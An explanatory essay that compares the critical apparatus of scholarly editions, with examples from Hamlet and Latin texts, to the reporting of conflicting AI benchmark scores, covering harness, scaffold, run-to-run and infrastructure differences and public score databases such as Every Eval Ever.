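# Listing every source's benchmark score, as a critical apparatus lists variant readings, or publishing one number

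## What a critical apparatus is and how AI scores are usually published

A critical apparatus is the set of notes in a scholarly edition that lists the different wordings in a text's surviving copies and indicates why the editor chose the one printed. Editors of the Bible, Greek and Latin authors, and Shakespeare use these notes. In 1550, the Paris printer Robert Estienne published the first Greek New Testament to include them.

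Artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar problem. Developers and outside testers measure AI models on standard tests, and two organisations can report different scores for the same model on the same test. People who compile comparisons usually print one score and leave out the others. Readers might be better served by something closer to an editor's notes on variant readings.

### Why copies differ

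Before printing, a text survived only if people copied it by hand, and they made mistakes. A scribe might jump from one phrase to a similar one further down and skip everything between. Scribes also changed texts on purpose, replacing a hard word with an easier one or adding a word to make the meaning clearer. The next scribe copied these mistakes and changes and introduced new ones. Printing reduced the problem but did not end it, because typesetters also misread the texts they were setting.

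Most ancient works do not survive in the author's own hand. The classicist Cynthia Damon explains in *Beyond Variants* that an editor who compares later copies can at best reconstruct their common ancestor, the archetype, which usually dates from centuries after the author.

Textual scholars call each surviving copy of a work a witness, and its wording at a given place a reading. A critical edition prints one continuous text made up of the readings the editor judges best (the adopted readings). The apparatus goes at the foot of the page or the back of the book.

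### One line of *Hamlet*

*Hamlet* survives in three early versions: two quartos, which were small single-play books, and the First Folio, a large collected edition. In act 4, the queen tells Laertes that his sister Ophelia has drowned, and his reply differs in each version. Shakespeare's *Hamlet (Quarto 1, 1603)* has "So, she is drownde". *Hamlet (Quarto 2, 1604)*, quoted here in modern spelling, has "Alas, then she is drowned". *Hamlet (Folio 1, 1623)* has a question, "Alas then, is she drown'd?"

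The Oxford edition of the complete works prints yet another reading. The table below shows the parts of an apparatus entry for the Oxford line, from left to right.

| Part of the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4.7.156 | The place: act 4, scene 7, line 156 |
| Alas, then is she drowned. | The lemma, meaning the words in the edition's own text to which the note applies |
| ] | The end of the lemma |
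| HIBBARD | The source of the adopted reading: G. R. Hibbard, a modern editor |
| ; | The break between one reading and the next |
| Alas then, is she drown'd? F | The reading of the First Folio, 1623 |
| Alas then is she drownd. Q3 | The reading of the Third Quarto, 1611, a later reprint |
| Alas, then, she is drownd. Q2 | The reading of the Second Quarto, 1604 |
| So, she is drownde: Q1 | The reading of the First Quarto, 1603 |

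The short labels (F, Q1 and so on) are called sigla (singular siglum). They save space, but their meaning depends on each edition's key. In the key that opens the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Textual Notes*, Q3 is the quarto of 1611, but some older editors used Q3 for a printing of 1605.

The most informative siglum in the entry is HIBBARD. It shows that the Oxford editors judged all four early texts faulty at this point and adopted a modern scholar's correction. No early witness has exactly the line that Oxford prints. Oxford's word order matches the Folio and its full stop matches the Second Quarto, so Laertes makes a statement.

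Other editors decided differently. The Folger edition follows the Second Quarto, and its entry for the line is only "she is] Q2; is she F". This is much quicker to read but leaves out more, including the Folio's question mark and the First Quarto's entirely different words. A modern text from Internet Shakespeare Editions prints the question, "Alas, then, is she drowned?" So three modern editions print three different lines, all based on the same few witnesses.

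Apparatuses also differ in how many witnesses they name. The University of Zurich's reference entry *Apparatus* gives an example with nine manuscripts of a Latin text. Six have *notae* in line 12 and three, labelled A, B and C, have *uotae*. A negative apparatus names only the witnesses that depart from the printed text, as in "12 notae] uotae ABC". A positive apparatus also names the witnesses that support it, as in "12 notae DFGLOP] uotae ABC". The negative form is shorter, but the reader has to know the full list of witnesses and assume that the unnamed ones agree. A manuscript missing the page with line 12 would look like a supporter. *Critical Apparatus*, part of the Text Encoding Initiative's widely used guidelines for digital editions, leaves the choice to the editor.

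### The apparatus as a store of arguments

Damon's more serious objection to those guidelines is that they treat the apparatus as a repository of variants, with individual readings as its crucial elements. Damon argues that the apparatus for Greek and Latin texts is a repository "of arguments" about variants. It should give readers what they need to understand why the text has the words it has, and to judge whether the editor chose well.

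Some of the arguments are very short. The manuscripts of Vegetius, a late Roman writer on warfare, fall into three families. In one passage, two families agree against the third, and the editor prints their reading. In another, two families have *imbuuntur* and one has *imbibuntur*, but the editor prints the minority reading. The editor explains this choice in the note with two words, *vix latine* ("hardly Latin"), and a dictionary reference. Without that explanation, readers could not tell from the note why the editor rejected the majority reading.

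A critical apparatus can list every manuscript's reading and still leave out the editor's argument for the one he printed. In a sentence by Sidonius Apollinaris, a fifth-century bishop, about how the river Po runs through and around Ravenna, a manuscript called F has *cetera* ("the rest") and all the others have *certa* ("a certain"). The editor André Loyen printed *cetera*. The family tree of the manuscripts, which scholars call a stemma, puts F at the end of a long line of descent. If the archetype had *cetera*, four scribes on separate branches must each have miscopied it as *certa*, which Damon finds extremely improbable. More likely, the archetype already had *certa* and a scribe changed it on the way to F. Loyen's choice therefore implies that the archetype was wrong and that a later scribe's alteration is the best available repair. A newcomer who saw only the list of readings would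 wrongly conclude that Loyen trusted F more than the other manuscripts.

Damon also tried producing an entry with software. Five modern editions of Ovid's *Amores* all print the preposition *a* in the first line of one poem, though the principal manuscripts lack it. The word determines whether the goddess Dawn is still arriving, which makes the poem a plea for her to wait, or has already come, which makes it a reproach. The editors report in their notes that lesser manuscripts have the preposition, and several summarise or point to arguments about whether to print it. Damon then gave a collation program one printed text and the three main manuscripts. The resulting entry recorded only that the edition has the word and the three manuscripts do not, which is less than even the briefest of the five editors had supplied. Damon would choose the notes of five editors over a record of the readings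 of five witnesses "every time".

Editors can also use notes to express doubt. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, one editor prints the transmitted words *mitis habebatur* and adds the note *suspectum* to warn that they may be wrong. Many online libraries of classical texts present the text without such notes, leaving what Damon calls "a deceptively smooth and satisfying surface".

This is a fairly demanding standard for AI scores. A table that lists every organisation's score for a model is only a list of variants until the compiler makes it an apparatus by marking a preferred score and explaining why the others were rejected.

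### Benchmarks, scores and release tables

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of grading the answers. A score is one model's result on it, often the percentage correct. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* compares benchmarks to school exams, but notes that nobody supervises benchmarks and that their questions stay the same from year to year, so a model may have seen the questions during training.

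A program called a harness feeds the model a benchmark's questions and grades its answers. For longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, testers also wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and take many steps. The setup consists of the harness, the scaffold, the prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on time and hardware, and the grading. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that choices at every stage of this process can change the result, so the same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark.

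In an editor's terms, the witness for a score is the test run that produced it. The score is first-party if the model's developer ran the test and third-party if someone else did.

In the tables of release announcements, each cell gives only one score. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with a table comparing them to other leading models. One row covers SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 scored 80.3%, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 69.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.6% and Google's Gemini 54.2%. Readers have to look outside the table to find out who tested GPT-5.5 or whether another tester got a different result.

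Third-party testers often go further and merge several benchmarks into one figure. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model an Intelligence Index score of 65, the highest of 74 models. The median for comparable models is 40.

Developers use benchmark scores to decide on funding, research and resource allocation, as Stanford University (2025) noted when reporting on faulty benchmark questions.

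Many of the numbers in such comparisons are also second-hand. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 22 of them, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports. Only eight reran the rivals under one common setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Copying is sometimes unavoidable because a developer may be unable to run a competitor's model. But a copied score adds no new evidence, and readers who don't know which scores the developer copied can't tell whether a gap comes from the models or from how people tested them.

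### Partial versions of an apparatus

Some compilers already do part of an editor's work. In a June 2026 comparison table, R&D World (2026) names the document behind each model's figures. One cell for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, reads "83.4 with Codex CLI", which identifies the scaffold, OpenAI's coding tool, alongside the score. The notes under the table also include what Damon would recognise as an argument about variants. They explain that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 84.3 and 88.0 on this benchmark, despite sharing the same underlying weights, because a safety filter sometimes interrupts Fable 5 in the middle of a task and hands the work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

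*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on how its developers trained an open model, comes closest to a full critical apparatus. Six columns of its main table contain scores measured by others, and an appendix gives the source of each one and the rule for choosing among sources. The model's own documentation comes first, then another developer's report or a public leaderboard, with a preference for sources that ran several models under one harness. If the benchmark's owner keeps a leaderboard, that overrides other reports of the same score. The developers discarded any score reported without its benchmark version, even one from the model's own maker. Because the report states this policy, readers can dispute it, which most tables don't allow. But the source table cites only the source of each printed score, so readers can't see the scores that were passed over.

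When sources conflict, *Rufus-Air* chooses one source's score. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, takes the median instead. It covers 51 models and 12 benchmarks, which makes 612 possible scores. It took 405 from publications, produced 159 with its own runs and left 48 empty. Of the 405, 25 are medians of conflicting published values. Where only two values conflicted, the median is a midpoint that nobody measured. Editors also print readings that no witness contains, as Oxford did with Laertes' line, but they name who proposed them and list what the witnesses have. The audit reports how many of its scores are medians, but a median alone doesn't show how far apart the sources were.

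That table has gaps because organisations test some models on some benchmarks and skip the rest. A negative apparatus, which names only the sources that differ from the adopted score, would mislead here because an organisation missing from the list may not have run the test. A useful list would have to name the source of every score, including those that match the adopted one.

In *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the newsletter writer tairc wants each leaderboard entry to carry a note on the exact system tested, the protocol, the grader, the uncertainty and the resources used. tairc calls a rank "a pointer, not a finding". Such a note would document one result in detail, but it has no place for a conflicting result from another tester. *LLMbench* (2026), which comes from the humanities, treats the texts that language models write as variants for close comparison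 but does not deal with the models' scores. No one appears to have proposed a critical apparatus for benchmark scores, so the comparison here draws on the two literatures separately.

### One number or a list

Suppose several organisations have scored the same model on the same benchmark and the scores differ. Should a publisher print only one score, or print one and list the others with their sources and the reasons for not choosing them?

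A single number is quick to read and easy to rank by. Despite the criticism, tairc grants that leaderboards make comparison possible because they hold the task, the metric and the format constant. A compiler who knows the harnesses probably also judges conflicting scores better than a reader in a hurry. Notes are also hard to read. Damon admits that extracting the arguments from an apparatus takes real work, and its readers are trained to do it. An untrained reader may just count entries and mistake five copies of a developer's own figure for five confirmations of it.

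A list shows readers that the sources disagree and by how much, and lets them check the compiler's choice. Because the list also records the reasons for that choice, someone with different needs can choose a different score from the same evidence. The textual critic Michael Reeve warned in 2000 that readers would trust electronic texts without an apparatus "further than any text merits", and a release table that gives only 80.3 encourages the same trust.

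The two positions are closer than they sound, since an edition with an apparatus still prints one text. Only a few editors refuse to choose. Monahan reports in *Editing Hamlet* that Ann Thompson and Neil Taylor's Arden *Hamlet* offers all three early versions and treats them with equal respect. For AI scores, then, the dispute is mostly over whether the rejected numbers and the reasons for rejecting them are worth the space and the reader's time. The analogy is weak in one respect, because two different scores for one model can both be correct if the testers used different setups, whereas Laertes' line presumably had an original wording that most of the witnesses got wrong.

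## When two scores belong in the same entry

The apparatus entry for Laertes' reply starts with a line number, so every reading listed after it is a version of what Laertes says at that line. Benchmark scores have no such reference, so a compiler who finds 0.637 and 0.488 for one model on one benchmark first has to work out whether the two scores measure the same thing.

That takes at least four facts about each score: the model, the version of the benchmark, the metric and the setup. Let S(m, b, k, u) stand for the average that model m would reach over many runs on benchmark version b, with metric k and setup u. The score x that a tester publishes after one run is then

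x = S(m, b, k, u) + d + e

where e is the luck of that run and d is the effect of any error, meaning anything that made the test run differently from its own description. Two published scores can therefore differ by chance, because of an error, or because the testers correctly measured different things.

Scores that differ only by chance belong in one entry, and the compiler can average them. A score with an error in it also belongs there, as a rejected reading with the reason beside it, as an editor records a scribe's slip. Correct scores that measure different things need separate entries, or at least labels that show what differs.

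### Three kinds of difference in one set of reruns

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) came across all three while checking old results. They reran 14 benchmarks on three open models and compared the new scores, question by question, with those released by HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford testing project.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time. The test samples each model's answers at random, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they must both succeed or both fail. That is about 90% at p = 0.95 and 50% at p = 0.5. Batzner and colleagues concluded that chance could explain the disagreement, but the old records kept one answer per question and the new ones kept five,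 so the comparison also includes a small difference in setup.

In the old records, the model Pythia-6.9B scored zero on a synthetic reasoning test. That score is an error, because the model's answers all began with a line break, which the software treated as the signal to stop, so the grader received empty text. The rerun used different serving software and produced real answers, which scored low but above zero.

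In the product-matching test, both sides had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no questions in common. Neither side had made a mistake in following the recipe. It draws a fixed random sample from a table, and an update to a data-handling library had changed the order of the table's rows. Anyone who compared the results by number would have been comparing answers to different questions, like an editor who collates two manuscripts line by line after one has lost a page.

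Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly in Pythia's answers. Batzner and colleagues suspected that the serving software caused them but could not separate it from other possible causes. An entry sometimes has to record that nobody knows why two scores differ.

### MMLU in 2023

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023 the company Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard of open models, and users noticed that it listed a far lower MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA-65B than Meta's own paper did.

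Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three programs that each reported an "MMLU score". One came from the Berkeley team that created the benchmark, one from HELM, and one from EleutherAI, whose harness the leaderboard used. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three.

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | Original program |
|---|---|---|---|
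| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

Falcon-40B ranks third under HELM and the original program, but first under EleutherAI's harness. The harness scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the other programs did, but scored the three weakest models six to ten points higher, so a compiler could not correct its scores by adding a fixed amount. The other programs put those three models close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

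Each program gave the models five solved examples, then the question and its lettered options. The text was nearly the same, but EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs differed more in how they got an answer from the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program can turn those probabilities into a choice among four options in several ways.

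The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, ignored every other token, and chose the letter with the highest probability. HELM had the model generate text and gave the point only if the model wrote the right letter. EleutherAI's harness added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each complete answer, the letter followed by its text, and chose the answer with the highest total.

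Three programs can all work as designed and still disagree about whether a model got an MMLU question right. One question asks how glucose gets into muscle cells. The right answer is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and C is "via hexokinase". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to an irrelevant word (Hugging Face's example is "Zygote"), 0.25 to the letter A, 0.10 to C, and less to B and D. The original program compares only the letters, so it picks A and awards the point. Under HELM, the model writes "Zygote" and gets no point. EleutherAI's harness compares the complete answers. If the text of A has a probability of 0.001 given its letter, and the shorter text of C has 0.02, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.00025 and 0.002, so the harness picks C and marks the model wrong.

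Hugging Face called the resulting numbers "not at all comparable", and by the test above they belong in separate entries. This includes the near-identical 0.637 and 0.636 for LLaMA-65B, because HELM and the original program extract answers differently. For Falcon-40B, their scores are more than a point apart.

Part of the gap may also have come from a bug. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, a user reported that the harness split text into tokens incorrectly, and that a later version raised LLaMA models' scores by around five points on average. Hugging Face's explanation does not separate the effect of such a bug from that of the method, so it is unclear how much of the 0.488 comes from each. EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the harness to match the original program.

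Hugging Face also asked which method was best but found no answer. Comparing only the four letters gives higher scores on average than comparing full answers, but it may help weak models too much by ruling out irrelevant answers for them. It also needs token probabilities, which companies with closed models do not always release. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) found that developers still often produced their MMLU scores inconsistently. In response, it introduced a leaderboard that used one standard prompt for every model and published all the raw answers.

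The problem persists even though MMLU is no longer a leading test. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two setups. One hid the answer options and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while the other listed the options and used the probability of the correct letter. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the results. The two setups ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. They ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently, and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other.

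These were small models early in training, where scores are least stable, and several choices changed at once. But Qian and colleagues also found that hiding the options gives developers more information about small models, while listing them becomes competitive for larger ones. Using a single format for every model would therefore make scores easier to match but some of them less informative.

### One loss, two perplexities

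Some scores that look like rivals are the same result in different units. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To compute it, a tester adds up the model's loss (its penalty for poor predictions) over the whole text, divides by the text's length, and raises e to that power. The length can be a count of tokens or of words:

token perplexity = e^(total loss / number of tokens)

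word perplexity = e^(total loss / number of words)

For Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues report a score of 5.47 when the loss is averaged over tokens and 8.79 when the same total loss is averaged over words. The scores differ only in their units, like a temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so an editor who prints 5.47 has no reason to reject 8.79 as a faulty reading.

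Unlike the MMLU scores, these numbers can be converted without running the model again. The logarithm of 8.79 is 1.28 times that of 5.47, so the text has about 1.28 Llama tokens per word, and raising the token figure to the power 1.28 gives the word figure. Another model needs its own conversion because it splits text differently. OPT-6.7B has 10.86 by tokens and 12.29 by words, which implies about 1.05 tokens per word. OPT's perplexity is therefore twice Llama's by tokens but only 1.4 times as high by words. A table that used tokens for one model and words for the other would make the comparison meaningless.

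### How far repeated runs differ

To judge whether two scores differ by more than chance, a compiler needs to know how much scores vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

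Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The model DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, but a tester who ran it once could have published anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. Rounding and the way servers process requests in batches made runs differ even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory repeat itself exactly. In one such pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then chose to "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" it in the other. One run went on to fix the bug, and the other broke the file.

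The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Two single runs of the same agent would then differ by more than about four points only one time in 20. Detecting a real gain takes more runs than most testers pay for. The usual formula for the number of runs per agent is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the gain, and the two constants set a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of noticing a gain that exists. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point gain takes nine runs per agent and a one-point gain takes 36.

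These figures come from open models, the best of which solved about 64% of the bugs. Scores for a model that solves nearly all of them have less room to vary. Even so, when two single-run scores from the same setup are three points apart, it is better for the compiler to treat them as two samples of one reading than as a conflict to settle.

Small tests are noisier. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with only 198 questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a similar problem on τ-bench, a customer service test. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267, a difference of four tasks in an experiment with only 15. The noise from running each task only once was about two tasks.

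### Hardware and API providers

Errors can be hard to tell apart from real differences in setup, as Anthropic found when its scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

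In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. They kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The score rose by six points from the strictest setting to the loosest.

Raising resources to three times the recommended level mostly removed faults. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four. The model could now succeed with methods that tight limits rule out, such as installing a large set of data-science tools where a leaner program would also have worked. The benchmark therefore favors economy under strict limits and the use of whatever is available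 under generous ones. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but they are different abilities, so neither score should be treated as a faulty version of the other.

The effect depends on the benchmark. When Anthropic gave models up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, scores rose by only 1.54 points. The engineers found the same pattern across several Claude models but have not tested other companies' models rigorously. They advise doubting any lead under three points on such tests until the testers have documented and matched their settings.

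API providers, the companies that run a model on their servers and sell access to it, cause more straightforward errors. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs each, and found that scores varied with the provider for every model. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. Others allowed shorter answers than they advertised, or refused requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch AI counted those refusals as wrong answers in this experiment. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model scored the same at "low", "medium" and "high". At least two of those three labels must have been wrong, although the score may have been accurate for the setting the model actually used.

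Providers served newer models worse than established ones, which is a problem for outside testers who want to publish soon after a release. If an early third-party score is lower than the developer's own, the developer may have exaggerated, or the provider may have had a bug. The interface a tester uses can also affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's.

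### Scaffolds

For agents, the choice of scaffold often changes scores far more than luck does. Epoch AI found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", collects examples of larger differences. The table below combines some of these examples with averages from the 60,000 attempts.

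| Benchmark | Model | Score with one scaffold | Score with another | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 Medium | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | Zhang and colleagues |
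| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral-2 | 34.9% (R2E-Gym) | 63.5% (nano-agent) | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% (R2E-Gym) | 31.4% (nano-agent) | Bjarnason and colleagues |

The last two rows matter most for an apparatus. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 solves twice as many bugs as DeepSWE-preview, but with R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE's developers used to train it, the two models are level. Whether Devstral-2 is better at fixing bugs therefore depends on the scaffold, and ten runs of each rule out luck as the reason.

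Zhang and colleagues argue from such cases that, among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the six best models scored within 4.9 points of each other with the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But theirs is a position paper, and its examples may not be typical, since striking ones are easier to find.

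*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, finds that scores depend more on the model than on the scaffold. In a statistical model fitted to agents' scores on many benchmarks, the best and worst models differ by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst scaffolds by only 0.087. The two results are compatible. The choice of model looks important when the models range widely in strength, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. The Harbor analysis also gives each scaffold one average effect across all models, so a scaffold that helps DeepSWE and hurts Devstral could have an average effect near zero.

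A compiler cannot ignore the scaffold, even if its importance relative to other factors is unsettled in general. Even in the Harbor data, the gap between scaffolds is nearly nine points, larger than many of the leads that developers advertise.

### Whether a model has one true score

Editors can call a reading wrong because they assume the author wrote one particular wording, though *Hamlet*, with its three early versions, may be an exception. It is much less clear that LLaMA-65B has a single correct MMLU score. It gets one score when a program compares the four answer letters and another when a program compares the full answers, and neither score is a corrupted copy of the other or of a lost original.

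Zhang and colleagues generalize this objection by writing an agent's score as B(M, H), a function of the model and the scaffold. They point out that people interpret the same number as describing the model, progress on the benchmark, or the complete agent, and argue that only the last interpretation is well defined. If they are right, an apparatus that lists scores under a model's name has no single correct score to reconstruct, and every score it rejects may be correct.

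The obvious reply is to fix the setup. Once the model, benchmark version, metric and setup are fixed, S(m, b, k, u) is a single number, and testers can estimate it more closely by repeating the test. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines its target in much the same way, as the average of a measurement over all the repetitions that could have happened. A reported score can then differ from that number through chance or error, so the editor's idea of a wrong reading makes sense again.

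Some testers already separate scores by setup. The SWE-bench team keeps one leaderboard for any kind of system and another, called Bash Only, where every model uses the same minimal scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* specifies the tools, the token limits and the 484 of 500 tasks that run reliably on Epoch AI's computers, and it gives each revision of the setup a version number. In February 2026 a major upgrade raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results. A model's scores from before and after the upgrade belong in separate entries, even though the tester, the model and the benchmark's name are the same.

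Taken literally, though, this rule would leave almost every entry with one score, because two organisations rarely match in every detail. Many of those details don't matter. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 unreliable tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, which is too small a difference to justify splitting an entry. A workable rule would ignore differences that testers have measured and found to be smaller than the noise, and split the entry over the rest.

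Even with a fixed setup, a score can be used to estimate two different things. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates can be nearly the same number, but the second is less certain because it depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe.

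The larger drawback is that a precise score for one model with one scaffold may be a poor guide to how the model performs with any other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this problem from about 30,000 attempts at tasks in nine agent benchmarks. Its reliability figure runs from 0 to 1 and compares real differences with the variation that could upset a ranking. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models alone from the same data.

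Their formula shows why. For a ranking of models tested on t tasks with s scaffolds,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + A/s + R/(t × s))

where M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, T comes from models suiting some tasks better than others, A from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and R is what remains. More tasks shrink T/t and the last term but do nothing to A/s. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. For a ranking of complete systems, by contrast, the differences that a scaffold makes count as part of what the test is trying to measure.

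These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues give a central estimate of 0.151 for how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models in Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.577. They also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which is a problem for an apparatus because it lists scores.

A compiler who wants a score that describes the model itself could instead average over setups. *Measured or Real?* does this for multiple-choice tests by changing the wording of the instructions and the order of the options on each repetition, so the average does not depend on a single prompt. But the average still depends on which setups someone chooses to include. A tester can easily generate hundreds of prompts but may have only two agent scaffolds, and an average over those mostly reflects which two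 they were.

Benchmark scores differ from variant readings in this way, but they can still be listed in an apparatus. The compiler just has to state the question at the head of each entry, which an editor of Ovid rarely needs to do. An entry for "LLaMA-65B on MMLU, comparing the four letters" would contain 0.636 and any later reruns of the same method, and a rerun that gave 0.488 would need an explanation. An entry for "LLaMA-65B on MMLU" could list 0.637, 0.488 and 0.636 together, if each were labelled with its method. The compiler would still have to print one first, but could not reject the others as wrong merely because they differ.

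## Public databases that collect rival scores

Three public systems from 2026 gather scores that different organisations have reported for the same model and benchmark. Every Eval Ever is a database that stores test results in one shared format. Evaluation Cards combines those results with descriptions of the benchmarks, and flags missing details and conflicting scores. Community Evals displays scores on the Hugging Face pages where people download models. Each system does part of the job of a critical apparatus, although its designers did not set out to build one.

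### Every Eval Ever

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the database Every Eval Ever in February 2026. By May it held about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors copy scores from papers and leaderboards or upload the logs of their own tests. Converter programs help translate this material from 31 formats into a shared one.

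Each record describes one test run of one model. It lists the model, the source of the score, the harness, and whether the tester was the model's developer, a third party or the contributor. It has fields for the service that ran the model, the temperature, the maximum answer length and other settings. It also shows whether higher or lower scores are better on each metric, because 0.31 is a good score on a test of toxic language but a poor one on a coding test. An optional companion file holds the result for each test item.

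Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory so that the database could include old results published with little more than a number. Every record must give the date it was created, but the date of the test is optional. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether an Epoch AI score for SWE-bench Verified predates the February 2026 upgrade that raised scores.

Every record has a randomly generated name, a UUID (universally unique identifier). The designers decided against building names from the model, benchmark and settings, which would have made records with the same details count as one run. They chose random names because a fixed list of settings may not identify a run, and because they wanted repeated and conflicting runs to stay visible.

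A UUID is a weaker label than a siglum because software generates one whenever someone creates a file, whereas an editor assigns a siglum after identifying the manuscript. If one contributor copies a score from a paper and another copies the same score from a leaderboard, a single test run gets two identifiers. The database's checking software warns of a likely duplicate when the model, benchmark, metric and tester all match, but it still accepts the record and leaves the merging to whoever analyses the data.

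Nobody can overwrite a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a "superseded" mark that points to its replacement. A record that came from faulty data also stays, because earlier studies may have used it, but it gets a "retracted" mark and a short reason.

Maintainers can also mark a record as "disputed". Batzner and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a contributor copies an agent's scores from a public leaderboard and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. They do not rule on which of two valid runs is correct. Nobody had disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues described this procedure, so it was an untested proposal.

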